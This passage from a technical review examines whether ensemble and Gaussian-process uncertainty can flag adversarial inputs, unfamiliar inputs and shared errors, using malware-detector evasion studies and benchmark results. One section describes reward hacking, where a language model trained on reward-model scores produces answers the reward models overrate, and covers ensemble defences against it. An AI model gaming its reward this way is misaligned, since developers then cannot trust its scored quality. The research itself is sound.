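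### Ordinary documents

A warning is only useful if it is rare on ordinary files. Smutz and Stavrou collected 100,000 PDFs from the web and email traffic of a real network, and antivirus scans months later identified 273 of them as malicious. The Contagio forest marked 1,611 of the harmless documents (1.6%) as uncertain, and the University forest marked 455 (0.46%). Neither forest labelled any malicious document "benign".

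Even at the lower rate, harmless documents marked uncertain outnumbered all the malicious ones. Smutz and Stavrou suggest sending uncertain files to a slower check that uses more resources, which is practical for a few hundred files in 100,000.

The uncertain files were also useful for training. From another 10,000 documents on the same network, Smutz and Stavrou took the 200 that the Contagio forest had marked uncertain or malicious, and added them to its training set with the correct labels. The number of harmless documents marked uncertain fell from 1,611 to 209. Adding all 10,000 documents instead reduced it only slightly further, to 182, and required labelling 50 times as many documents. The 0.2% uncertain rate that the paper highlights matches the forest retrained on all 10,000, so a forest not trained on local documents will probably do worse.

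In both cases, retraining also reduced the share of "malicious" votes for 14 malicious documents from more than half to less than half. These documents still fell into the uncertain category, but a plain majority vote would have missed them.

### Attacks on the PDF detector

Two other research groups had already published attacks on PDFrate. Šrndić and Laskov added decoy elements to malicious documents so that their features looked more like those of harmless ones. They varied how much the attacker knew about PDFrate's training data and type of classifier, but always assumed the attacker knew the features. They also included an attack designed to exploit the smooth decision boundary of an SVM. Maiorca and colleagues instead hid malicious content inside harmless documents.

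Smutz and Stavrou tested 100 documents for each attack. The table shows how many the Contagio forest accepted as benign, first by majority vote and then with the uncertain category:

| Attack | Accepted by majority vote | Accepted with the uncertain category |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys, features known | 72 | 2 |
| Decoys, features and training data known | 74 | 10 |
| Decoys, features and classifier type known | 85 | 7 |
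| Decoys, all three known | 95 | 33 |
| SVM attack, features known | 99 | 7 |
| SVM attack, features and training data known | 99 | 4 |
| Hidden program | 99 | 77 |
| Hidden script | 97 | 30 |
| Hidden PDF | 100 | 93 |

The uncertain category stopped most of the decoy attacks, but it was much less reliable when the attacker could build a close copy of the forest. Although none of these attackers was trying to defeat the agreement check, an attacker who keeps lowering the share of "malicious" votes after it falls below one half also raises agreement on the wrong answer, so attacking the forest's score also attacks the check. According to the 2015 report, the decoys could influence only 68 of the 202 features, which may be why so few of them got more than three quarters of the trees to vote "benign".

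Hidden content was harder to detect. The University forest did much better here, accepting none of the hidden programs or scripts, but it accepted 81 of the 100 hidden PDFs. PDFrate did not unpack the embedded documents, so its features contained almost no trace of them. When the same malicious PDF was extracted, at least 97.6% of the trees in either forest voted it malicious. Disagreement can't reveal a difference that is missing from the features, which is also the problem with feature collapse in neural networks.

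The threshold controls the trade-off between missed attacks and extra checks. For the University forest, against decoys from an attacker who knows the features and the type of classifier, the results were:

| Agreement threshold | Harmless documents marked uncertain | Attacks accepted as benign |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (majority vote) | 0% | 84% |
| 30% | 0.26% | 12% |
| 50% | 0.46% | 7% |
| 80% | 1.27% | 0% |

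The attackers hadn't adapted to the 80% threshold, which may make it look better than it is. Smutz and Stavrou advise operators to consider hiding exact scores, because an attacker can use them to see whether each change helps. They also found that keeping the training data secret made evasion harder.

### New families of Android malware

Smutz and Stavrou also tested the method on Drebin, a detector for malicious Android apps. Drebin uses a linear SVM, so they replaced the SVM with a forest of 1,000 trees and used fewer features. The data contained 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones. With a majority vote, the forest detected 92.3% of the malicious apps and wrongly flagged 1.06% of the harmless ones, which was slightly worse than the SVM's performance.

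They then removed each of 20 malware families from the training data in turn and tested the forest on the removed family. On average, it marked 75.2% of the unseen family as uncertain and 8.2% as malicious. The original SVM labelled 50.6% as malicious.

The comparison favours the forest because it could flag more harmless apps. At the 50% threshold, the forest marked about 4.5% of harmless apps as uncertain and another 0.35% as malicious, whereas the SVM's false alarm rate was about 1%. The SVM would have caught more of the new malware if its threshold had also flagged 4.9% of harmless apps. The test also covers unfamiliar malware rather than evasion, since nobody had altered the apps to fool the forest.

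Two of the families still escaped detection almost completely. For one, Drebin's features were too weak to identify the malware at all. The trees could detect the other after training on examples of it, but without those examples they mostly agreed that its apps were harmless.

### Why feature subsets mattered for SVMs

The SVM attack was very effective against a single SVM, which rated the altered documents only 8.9% likely to be malicious on average. Smutz and Stavrou then built ensembles of 100 SVMs, each voting for one class, and tried two ways of making the members differ.

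Training each SVM on a random part of the data didn't help. Whether the parts contained 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the documents, the ensemble accepted every attack as benign. Giving each SVM a random subset of the features worked much better, but only within a narrow range. The table shows how many of 100 documents received an acceptable answer, which is "benign" for harmless documents and "malicious" or "uncertain" for the rest:

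| Features per SVM | Harmless | Ordinary malicious | Attack, features known | Attack, features and training data known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% | 41 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 93 | 98 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% | 94 | 98 | 5 | 1 |

SVMs trained on different samples of the same documents presumably learn similar boundaries from the same features, so an alteration that pushes a document across one boundary pushes it across nearly all of them. When each SVM is instead trained on its own subset of the features, an alteration affects only the SVMs that use the altered features, much as when only x₁ changes in the two-feature forest.

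Suppose each of 100 SVMs uses a random 10% of the features, and altering one feature is enough to change the vote of any SVM that uses it. Altering one feature then changes about 10 votes. To get more than 75 votes for "benign", the attacker has to alter at least 14 features, because the expected share of SVMs that use at least one of 14 altered features is 1 − 0.9^14, or 77%. If every SVM used all the features, altering one would be enough.

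This calculation doesn't explain why the defence failed so abruptly between 10% and 12.5%. At 12.5%, the attacker would still need to alter 11 features. The sharp change suggests that the right setting could easily differ for another attack or data set, and Smutz and Stavrou say careful tuning is critical. They argue that the attack is infeasible against such an ensemble because there is no longer a single predictable boundary, but they tested documents built to fool one SVM, not the ensemble.

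### Gaussian process uncertainty under attack

A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel seems better suited to the task because its variance rises with distance from the training data. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) expected altered inputs to lie farther from the data than ordinary ones and therefore have higher variance. They tested this on spam, PDF malware and two pairs of handwritten digits. Some attacks targeted the Gaussian process directly, while others targeted neural networks or SVMs and relied on the same alterations also working against the Gaussian process.

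As a simple detector, they rejected an input if the mean or variance of its discriminant fell outside the range of 95% of ordinary test inputs. The rates below are for three types of attack. The first changes a few features a lot, the second changes every feature by the same large amount, and the third minimises the total Euclidean distance:

| Data | Ordinary inputs rejected | A few features | All features, large change | Smallest Euclidean change |
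|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1% | 97–100% | 89–100% | 0–0.2% |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 8.9% | 6–31% | 48–100% | 0–0.2% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.4% | 0% | 0–0.05% | 0% |
| PDF malware | 11.0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

The detector caught the cruder attacks on spam, but it rejected attacks that made the smallest Euclidean changes less often than ordinary email. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this is related to the RBF kernel, which measures Euclidean distance, so an attack that keeps that distance small may barely change its output. They left tests with other kernels for future work.

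The failure on the digits 3 and 8 probably has another cause. Even for ordinary test images, one reported quantity had an average size of only about 10^-8. It is labelled a variance in the table's caption but described as the mean of the discriminant in the text, and only a mean should shrink towards 0 as inputs move away from the data. If it is the mean, the fitted length scale was so short that the classifier treated nearly every image as far from the training data. It could still classify 94.4% correctly from the sign of the mean, but it could not become noticeably less certain about an altered image.

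Grosse and colleagues also measured the variance of a second model, which uses a Gaussian process to compress the inputs and an SVM to classify the result. Larger changes to the input didn't reliably produce higher variance. On spam, attacks on a few features raised the average variance by up to about 40 times, while the smallest Euclidean changes lowered it by more than a third. On the digits 3 and 8, it hardly changed under any attack. On 1 and 9, some large changes reduced it from 0.0083 to about 0.006.

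Low uncertainty does no harm if the classifier still labels the altered input correctly. On PDF malware, the Gaussian process classifier was at least 94.8% accurate under every attack but one. That attack, which changed a few features and targeted this classifier directly, reduced its accuracy to 67.5%, and the classifier rejected no inputs.

Attacks built for other models transferred unevenly to the Gaussian process. Grosse and colleagues tested attacks that minimize the Euclidean size of the change, using eight combinations of data and source model. The Gaussian process's accuracy fell to between 53% and 72% in five of them and stayed above 95% in the other three. For example, it correctly classified 99.8% of the images of 1s and 9s built to fool an ordinary neural network.

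### Attacks that require low uncertainty

The 2017 attacks weren't designed to keep the variance low. A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for the smallest change to an input that satisfied two conditions:

- The classifier gives the wrong class a confidence of more than 0.95.
- Its uncertainty is no higher than for the original input.

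The attacks succeeded for 100% of the inputs on a Gaussian process classifier, although confidence was often just short of the target, at about 0.948. The tasks were small, with two classes and 750 training examples each: spam, two pairs of digits and two pairs of clothing items.

Requiring low uncertainty barely made the attack harder. For the digits 3 and 8, the average change per feature was 0.029 without this requirement and 0.030 with it. For 1 and 9, it was 0.053 either way. On spam, it rose from 0.006 to 0.008.

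For detectors based on mutual information, this follows from the decomposition of entropy, because disagreement can't exceed the total entropy of the averaged prediction. That limit is 0.29 bits at an averaged probability of 0.95 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. An attacker who makes the averaged prediction confidently wrong therefore also removes most of the possible disagreement without trying to. The variance v of a Gaussian process has no such limit, because a large mean can make the prediction confident even when v is high. A detector that uses v therefore requires the second condition.

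The result is consistent with the distance awareness of an RBF kernel. If v is low, the altered input must be close to training examples by the kernel's measure of distance. The classifier therefore correctly treats the input as familiar but misclassifies it.

Grosse and colleagues then tested the altered inputs on other models. Accuracy fell on a second Gaussian process trained on different data, an ordinary neural network and a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many possible weights. When the Bayesian network misclassified these inputs, it often had high confidence and low uncertainty. By contrast, its wrong answers tended to have higher uncertainty on unaltered inputs and on inputs made with a well-known attack on an ordinary neural network.

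They conclude that such uncertainty measures can't be used as a defence. That seems right when the attacker can study a similar Gaussian process. The 2017 results suggest that the measures might still work as a partial filter against attackers who ignore uncertainty, at least on spam.

### Choosing what the classifier will predict

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) turned this into a general method. The attacker chooses a target for the averaged prediction, then searches within a permitted distance of the original input for the one whose prediction is closest to that target. The target can be a single quantity, such as the entropy, or the whole set of class probabilities. An attacker could therefore make the model confident about unfamiliar inputs, or uncertain about familiar ones, which could overwhelm people who have to review every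 uncertain case.

Arce and colleagues show that averaging over many discriminants doesn't make this search too difficult, because an attacker can estimate how each change to the input would affect the average from a random sample of the discriminants. Their basic attack assumes full knowledge of the model, and they extend it to attackers with partial knowledge. They report strong results for attacks on uncertainty. They also cite 2024 research showing that Bayesian methods don't guarantee resistance to evasion, although some earlier studies had suggested they might.

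Attacks designed only to cause a wrong answer can also reduce uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three strong attacks on CLIP, a model trained on images and text, with a perturbation limit of 1/255. On most of 16 data sets, accuracy and entropy both fell, so CLIP became less accurate but more confident. In those cases, an entropy threshold would flag the altered images less often than the originals. CLIP is a single model, so the results concern entropy, not disagreement among the members of an ensemble.

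### Training against attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. It helps, but the uncertainty still gets worse under attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) includes results for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Accuracy | AUROC of the uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 0.868 |
| Corrupted | 76.1% | 0.851 |
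| Attacked | 54.7% | 0.777 |

Here AUROC presumably measures how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones, not OOD inputs from familiar ones. The uncertainty score remains informative when the classifier is wrong almost half the time. But this standard attack targeted only the predicted class, and an attack that also targeted the uncertainty score would probably reduce the AUROC further.

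*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that an adversarially trained model, nominally robust to standard attacks, performed poorly when the attack targeted its entropy. The paper's alternative, a mixture model, kept its predictions reliable on handwritten digits. The CLIP paper reports that its own form of adversarial training restores calibrated uncertainty on attacked images. Both methods are new and were tested by their inventors, and defences of this kind have often failed once other researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

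### Guarantees for Gaussian process classifiers

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe, because a better attack might succeed. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) calculate limits on the predicted class's probability that hold for every attack within a box around a test input. In a two-class problem, if that probability stays above 0.5 throughout the box, no alteration within the box can change the classifier's answer.

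Their algorithm finds this lowest probability in stages:

1. Calculate limits on the mean and variance of the discriminant over the whole box.
2. Convert them into a lower limit on the class probability, and evaluate the classifier at a point in the box to get an upper limit on the minimum.
3. If the two limits are too far apart, split the box in half and repeat for each part.

Suppose the mean m is at least 1.5 everywhere in the box and the variance v is at most 2. The approximation from the Gaussian process section then gives a probability of at least sigmoid(1.5 / √(1 + 2π/8)), or about 0.75. If the lower bound on m were −0.5 instead, the calculation couldn't rule out a probability below 0.5, and the algorithm would have to examine smaller boxes. Patanè and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches any chosen precision in a finite number of steps.

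They compared these limits with a simple attack that follows the slope of the Gaussian process's mean. For each of four selected test points, the algorithm found that a wrong answer was possible in a large enough box. The attack missed this for two of them. At one, the slope led away from the decision boundary, so a larger change in that direction could never produce a wrong answer.

How the Gaussian process was fitted also affected its robustness. Patanè and colleagues measured how much the class probability could vary within a small box around each of 50 test points per data set. The probability varied less with expectation propagation than with Laplace's method on all four data sets, and about five times less on two of them. Tuning the kernel for more rounds also made the classifier more robust. They interpret these results as evidence that a more accurate posterior makes a Gaussian process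 harder to attack.

The main obstacle is computing time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features an attacker can change. For images of 14 by 14 pixels, Patanè and colleagues limited the attacker to the most salient parts, about 10 pixels in their illustrated examples. A guarantee for 10 of 196 pixels doesn't rule out an attack that changes the others.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) gives a bound that covers the whole input domain instead of a box around one test point. It limits how many features an attacker can change, and reports a classifier that is accurate and provably robust. But Patanè and colleagues point out that the bound uses only the mean of the discriminant and ignores the variance.

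Neither guarantee covers a detector that uses disagreement. Patanè and colleagues calculate limits on the variance as an intermediate step, and one could in principle use them to prove that v stays high enough to trigger a warning for every alteration within a box. This would help only where v was already high. The detector would still miss an attack that ends close to the training data.

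## What disagreement measures and what it misses

Disagreement measures how much doubt the training data leave about the discriminant. People use it for different purposes: to judge whether an input is new, whether an answer is likely to be wrong, or whether an example is worth labelling. It can be a poor guide to each of these even without an attacker, whichever kind of multi-discriminant model is used.

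### Doubt about the class and novelty

An OOD detector has to determine whether an input comes from the training distribution, but a classifier's uncertainty is about which known class to choose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no refinement of the classifier's uncertainty can fix this mismatch.

Familiar inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits. When Li and colleagues used standard confidence scores to separate these photographs from images of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

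Mutual information should help with the ambiguous photographs, because it leaves out the members' average entropy. But it doesn't help with the dogs if every member relies on features that dogs share with trucks.

The ideal score for OOD detection, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out, is

p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

where p_OOD and p_ID are the probability densities of unfamiliar and familiar inputs. No other score detects more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The labels don't appear in this ratio. If someone relabelled the car and bicycle photographs by colour, the ratio for a horse would stay the same, but the discriminants would change, and so would their disagreement about the horse.

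Nobody knows p_OOD, the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, in advance, so every detector has to assume something about it. A detector that uses disagreement assumes, in effect, that unfamiliar inputs are the ones whose class the training data don't determine. This is often a reasonable guess, but it becomes less reasonable as the training set grows.

### Why more data can hide unfamiliar inputs

Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar examples accumulate. Li and colleagues argue that with infinitely many examples, the posterior collapses onto one discriminant, leaving no disagreement to measure. Yet OOD inputs still exist, such as a horse shown to a classifier trained only on cars and bicycles, however many photographs of them it was trained on.

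They illustrated this with a linear output layer that separates airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet. They used Laplace's method to approximate the posterior over the layer's weights. As the number of training examples grew, the posterior narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching the performance of the single most probable set of weights.

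The confidence they plot is the largest averaged class probability, which includes aleatoric uncertainty. One might hope that mutual information would hold up better. With a linear discriminant, it doesn't have to. Take f(x) = w·x, where w has a mean of 1, and suppose that x = 1 is a familiar input and x = 10 is far from the data. A hundred times as much data reduces the variance of w by a factor of about 100:

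| Variance of w | Disagreement at x = 1 (bits) | Disagreement at x = 10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.0025 | 0.00035 | 0.00001 |

With little data, disagreement is about four times as high for the distant input as for the familiar one. With more data, it is far lower for the distant input, because practically every line gives x = 10 a probability very close to 1. Any threshold that flags the distant input then flags the familiar one too.

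The variance v of the discriminant would still rank the inputs correctly, since it is 100 times as large at x = 10 as at x = 1 in both rows. But v shrinks at every input as the data grows, so a detector's threshold would have to fall too.

### Does the argument hold for an RBF Gaussian process?

With an RBF kernel, a training example has almost no influence a few length scales away, so the variance there should survive any realistic amount of data. To check this, suppose the training inputs lie evenly between −2 and 2, and consider the variance at x = 5. Both kernels below start with a variance of 4 at that point, and the RBF kernel has a length scale of 1. Under Laplace's method, each label adds at most p(1 − p) = 1/4 to the precision of f at its own input. The table assumes this maximum, so it shows the fastest possible shrinkage:

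| Training examples | v at x = 5, linear kernel | v at x = 5, RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.63 | Above 3.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.0075 | Above 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000075 | Above 3.8 |

Training on a million examples reduces the RBF variance at x = 5 by less than 5%, while the variance near the training inputs falls towards 0. Extra data therefore make the unfamiliar input stand out more. The claim that epistemic uncertainty becomes worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as data accumulate is wrong for this model, as long as the kernel stays fixed.

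With an RBF kernel, the argument holds in the limit of infinite data. Functions drawn from an RBF Gaussian process are so smooth that their values on any interval determine them everywhere, so infinitely many examples between −2 and 2 would remove the variance at x = 5 too. Rougher kernels, such as the Matérn family, keep some variance there even in the limit. But the table suggests that this limit doesn't matter in practice.

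A more serious problem is that people rarely keep the kernel fixed. Grefsrud and colleagues' fitted output variance fell as the training set grew, which lowers v everywhere. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) also warns of feature collapse when the Gaussian process sits on top of a neural network. If the network gives the horse the features of a bicycle, more data can't make the horse stand out.

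### Errors that every member shares

Even on familiar inputs, members can agree and be wrong. Write the prediction of member i as

fᵢ = truth + b + eᵢ

where b is an error common to all the members and eᵢ is the member's own deviation. The spread of the predictions depends only on the eᵢ, because b drops out when one prediction is subtracted from another. An ensemble could be off by any amount without disagreeing at all.

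*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) gives a clear example from a regression task. Chavare trained ten neural networks to imitate a simulation of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The networks had the same design and the same 85 training runs, and differed only in their random seeds. Each predicted how far one point on the beam moves at 101 moments during the crash. Nine had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, while the tenth trained badly and had an error of 6.69%.

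A band of two standard deviations on either side of the ensemble's average should contain the simulated value about 95% of the time. On the five test runs, it did much worse:

| Test run | Average width of the band (mm) | Moments within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 | 5% |
| 37 | 3.7 | 6% |
| 83 | 10.0 | 65% |
| 5 | 11.1 | 67% |
| 33 | 11.1 | 67% |

The average was 42.2%. On runs 16 and 37, the nine good networks gave almost the same, slightly wrong answer. In run 16 the band extended only about 1.2 mm to each side, so a shared error of 2 mm put the true value outside it. On the other three runs, the badly trained network widened the band, which restored some of the coverage.

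Those three runs are also the ones whose listed steel thickness exceeds 2.6 mm, the stated maximum of the design range. Chavare doesn't comment on this. If the listed values are right, the ensemble did become less certain on unusual designs, though mostly because of one bad member.

Chavare also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which covered 100% of the moments on every run, but its bands were between 12.6 and 15.3 mm wide on all five runs, and its average error was 4.5%, compared with 2.9% for the ensemble. It seems to have achieved full coverage because its bands were wide everywhere, not because they widened for the difficult cases. The comparison uses only five runs and one point on the beam, and neighbouring moments in a crash aren't independent, so the exact percentages mean little, though the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

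People can measure shared error on held-out data and correct for it. Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA trained five networks to predict air pressure and friction on the surfaces of fastback cars. The networks' 95% intervals initially covered 68% of the values on new fastbacks. The researchers used 100 other fastbacks to measure how much too narrow the intervals were, then multiplied the standard deviations by 2.6 to 3.4. Coverage rose to 95% and stayed there on notchbacks and estate cars, which were not in the training data.

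Multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor corrects the average interval width, but two inputs with the same spread still get the same interval, even if the members share a large error on only one of them. The ranking of the inputs by uncertainty also stays the same. On estate cars, the ensemble's pressure error was 35% higher than on fastbacks, but its spread was only 11% higher, and scaling both spreads by the same factor would leave that 11% difference unchanged.

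Classifiers have the same problem. The forest that gave about 92% of its votes to the wrong road sign had 500 trees, and more trees of the same kind would have voted the same way. Members can expose a shared error only if they differ in something relevant to it, as the SVMs with separate feature subsets did in the malware tests.

### Ensembles of reward models

Shared errors have practical consequences in language model training. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model scores each answer, and its predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is the sigmoid of A's score minus B's, so this difference is a discriminant.

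The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This moves its answers away from those the reward model learned from and towards those it overrates. When the score rises but the quality doesn't, researchers call this reward hacking. It resembles an evasion attack, except that the training process produces the inputs that fool the reward model.

An obvious defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree, for instance by ranking answers by their lowest score. Suppose three reward models score one answer 2, 2 and 2, and another 4, 4 and −1. The second answer has the higher average, but the first ranks higher by lowest score. But if all three models overrate long answers, padding an answer might raise its scores to 4, 4 and 4, and the defence would accept it.

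In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models. Reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could score a newly trained language model's answers very differently, so there was disagreement for an ensemble to use. Ensembles reduced reward hacking compared with a single reward model. They worked better when each member started from a separately pretrained language model than when the members shared the pretraining and differed only in the seed for the final training stage. But even the more varied ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made some of the same mistakes.

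That result fits the formula for shared error. Separate pretraining turns part of the common error b into individual deviations eᵢ, which show up as disagreement within the ensemble. Errors that come from the human preferences stay in b, because every member learns from the same comparisons. Separate pretraining also takes far more compute than changing a seed.

### What a good OOD score predicts

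Researchers often judge a method's epistemic uncertainty by how well it detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Two other common tests are selective prediction, where the classifier declines to answer its most uncertain inputs, and active learning. If all three measured the same quality, a method that did well on one would do well on the others.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, showed that the best way to measure disagreement depends on the task. They define epistemic uncertainty as the loss of the averaged prediction minus the loss of someone who knew which member was right. This difference is mutual information when the loss is logarithmic. With a zero-one loss, which counts only whether the predicted class is wrong, it is positive only if some members favour a different class from the average.

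For example, suppose half the members give the positive class a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.99. The mutual information is 0.21 bits, but the zero-one measure is 0 because every member predicts the positive class. If half the members give 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the zero-one measure is 0.45.

Mutual information was better than the zero-one measure at OOD detection. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and an ensemble of networks, its AUROC was 0.856 to 0.872 on three OOD sets, compared with 0.758 to 0.776 for the zero-one measure. In active learning, the zero-one measure did better, reaching a given accuracy with the fewest labels. Hofman and colleagues explain that a label is most useful where plausible discriminants choose different classes rather than merely differ in confidence.

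Selective prediction should use total uncertainty rather than either of these measures. Hofman and colleagues prove that the best inputs to reject are those with the highest expected loss, which total uncertainty measures. If all the members give an input a 50% chance of belonging to each of two classes, their disagreement is zero, but the classifier will still be wrong on about half of such inputs.

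Paplhám and colleagues compared methods instead of measures. They argue that mutual information really estimates regret, the extra loss a classifier incurs on an input compared with the best possible predictor. Measuring true regret requires the true class probabilities, so they used images that many people had labelled. One set, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 photographs. They ranked fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SNGP, by how well each did on every task. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation:

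| Tasks compared | CIFAR-10H | Specialised images (median of five sets) | Ages of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret and OOD detection | 0.18 near, 0.04 far | 0.21 | 0.64 near, 0.47 far |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| OOD detection and active learning | 0.34 near, 0.35 far | −0.21 | 0.21 near, 0.31 far |

On CIFAR-10H, methods' ranking on OOD detection correlates only weakly (0.18) with their ranking on identifying their own avoidable errors. The avoidable-error ranking correlates at 0.96 with the selective-prediction ranking, so the correlation between OOD detection and selective prediction must lie roughly between −0.1 and 0.45.

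With only fourteen methods, a measured correlation of 0.18 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65, if the methods were a random sample of possible methods. But random variation between training runs doesn't explain the result, because two runs with different seeds ranked the methods by regret almost identically (correlation 0.93). Near-OOD and far-OOD detection were also strongly correlated, at 0.92.

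The high agreement between regret and selective prediction depends on the data. On most of these sets, the inputs with the highest total loss also had the highest regret, so one score served both purposes. On one set of tree photographs, where most of the remaining loss was aleatoric for networks trained on the full range of people's labels, the correlation fell to 0.25.

Even a perfect estimate of regret wouldn't be ideal for active learning. Paplhám and colleagues selected the images with the highest *true* regret for labelling. On the specialised image sets, this performed about as well as random selection or worse, and standard uncertainty scores generally did better. An odd image can have high regret but resemble almost no other images, so labelling it improves few other predictions.

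This objection applies more to treating one benchmark as proof of general quality than to disagreement itself. An ensemble that detects textures well may still be the right choice for a system that will encounter unknown objects, but its AUROC on textures isn't evidence that the system will flag familiar objects it misclassifies.

### Measuring distance or density directly

If the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs, one can skip the discriminants and compare the input with the training data. A standard method computes the Mahalanobis distance between an input's features h and the nearest class average:

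d²(x) = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Using Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest training example or fit a density model to the training data.

These methods don't need several classifiers. The main costs are:

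| Detector | Extra training | Work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks | Nine more networks | Ten network evaluations |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network already uses dropout | Often 20 or more evaluations |
| Gaussian process output layer | Training the layer with the network | One evaluation |
| Mahalanobis distance | One pass through the training data | One evaluation and a few matrix products |
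| Nearest neighbour | One pass through the training data | One evaluation and a search |
| Separate density model | A second model | One evaluation of each model |

With 512 features and ten classes, the Mahalanobis method stores about 267,000 numbers. A nearest-neighbour method that keeps the features of 50,000 images stores 25.6 million.

An exact Gaussian process on the raw inputs needs even more computation when there are many training examples. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) compared an exact RBF-kernel Gaussian process with an ensemble of 40 small networks on a regression task from fluid dynamics. Outside the training range, the Gaussian process was the most accurate by a small margin. The ensemble had the better log-likelihood, which scores both the error and the predicted uncertainty.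 Distance awareness alone therefore didn't give the Gaussian process the most suitable amount of uncertainty.

### Irrelevant features

A distance counts every feature, including those that have nothing to do with what makes an input unusual. Suppose the 512 features are independent, and an OOD input differs from familiar ones by 5 standard deviations in one of them. This raises its squared distance by 25 on average. But the squared distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of about 32, so the AUROC is only about 0.71. If the distance used only 32 features, including the unusual one, the AUROC would be about 0.95.

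Li and colleagues found the same effect in real networks trained on ImageNet. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the OOD images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

Disagreement can be better at flagging such an input. If plausible discriminants give the unusual feature different weights, a large change in it will make their outputs differ, and the other 511 features won't hide the difference. If they all ignore the feature, or all give it the same weight, disagreement misses the input too.

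### Inputs that only one method catches

The four-point example shows the opposite case. The separating lines all agree at (10, 0), but a distance detector easily flags this input because the nearest training example is 9 units away. Distance is generally the better signal for inputs far from the training data in a direction where the discriminants agree.

Tangsali and colleagues' tests on simulated airflow offer some evidence that the best method depends on the change. They measured how well the average uncertainty over a whole case separated new cases from familiar ones:

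| New cases | Gaussian process layer | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback cars | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Estate cars | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Aircraft wing sections at steeper angles than in training | 0.91 | 0.77 | Not tested |

The values are AUROCs, and those for the Gaussian process use only its epistemic variance. The wing sections lie outside the training range in a single known quantity, the angle of the oncoming air, which suits a distance-based method. Some angles were above the training range and others were below it. The ensemble was the best at recognising a new body shape, but none of the three methods could reliably tell notchbacks from the fastbacks in the training data.

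Both approaches fail on unfamiliar inputs that have familiar features. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. To estimate the best achievable result, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which no real detector could do. This classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet from similar new classes was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect, even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data.

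They call this error irreducible, but their test covers the features of one network at a time. In an ensemble of separately trained networks, a dog that has the same features as a cat in one network may have different features in another. The ensemble loses this advantage if all its networks discard the same information, which is more likely when they are trained on the same task.

### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

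Density models estimate only p_ID, the denominator of the ideal ratio, so they don't fully measure novelty. Li and colleagues give an example with one feature, where familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags anything far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far to the left of 0 flags anything far to the right and gets 0.921, the best possible AUROC in this example.

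The same thing happened with ImageNet features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the covariance matrix in steps with a generic one. Detection of out-of-distribution images improved at every step.

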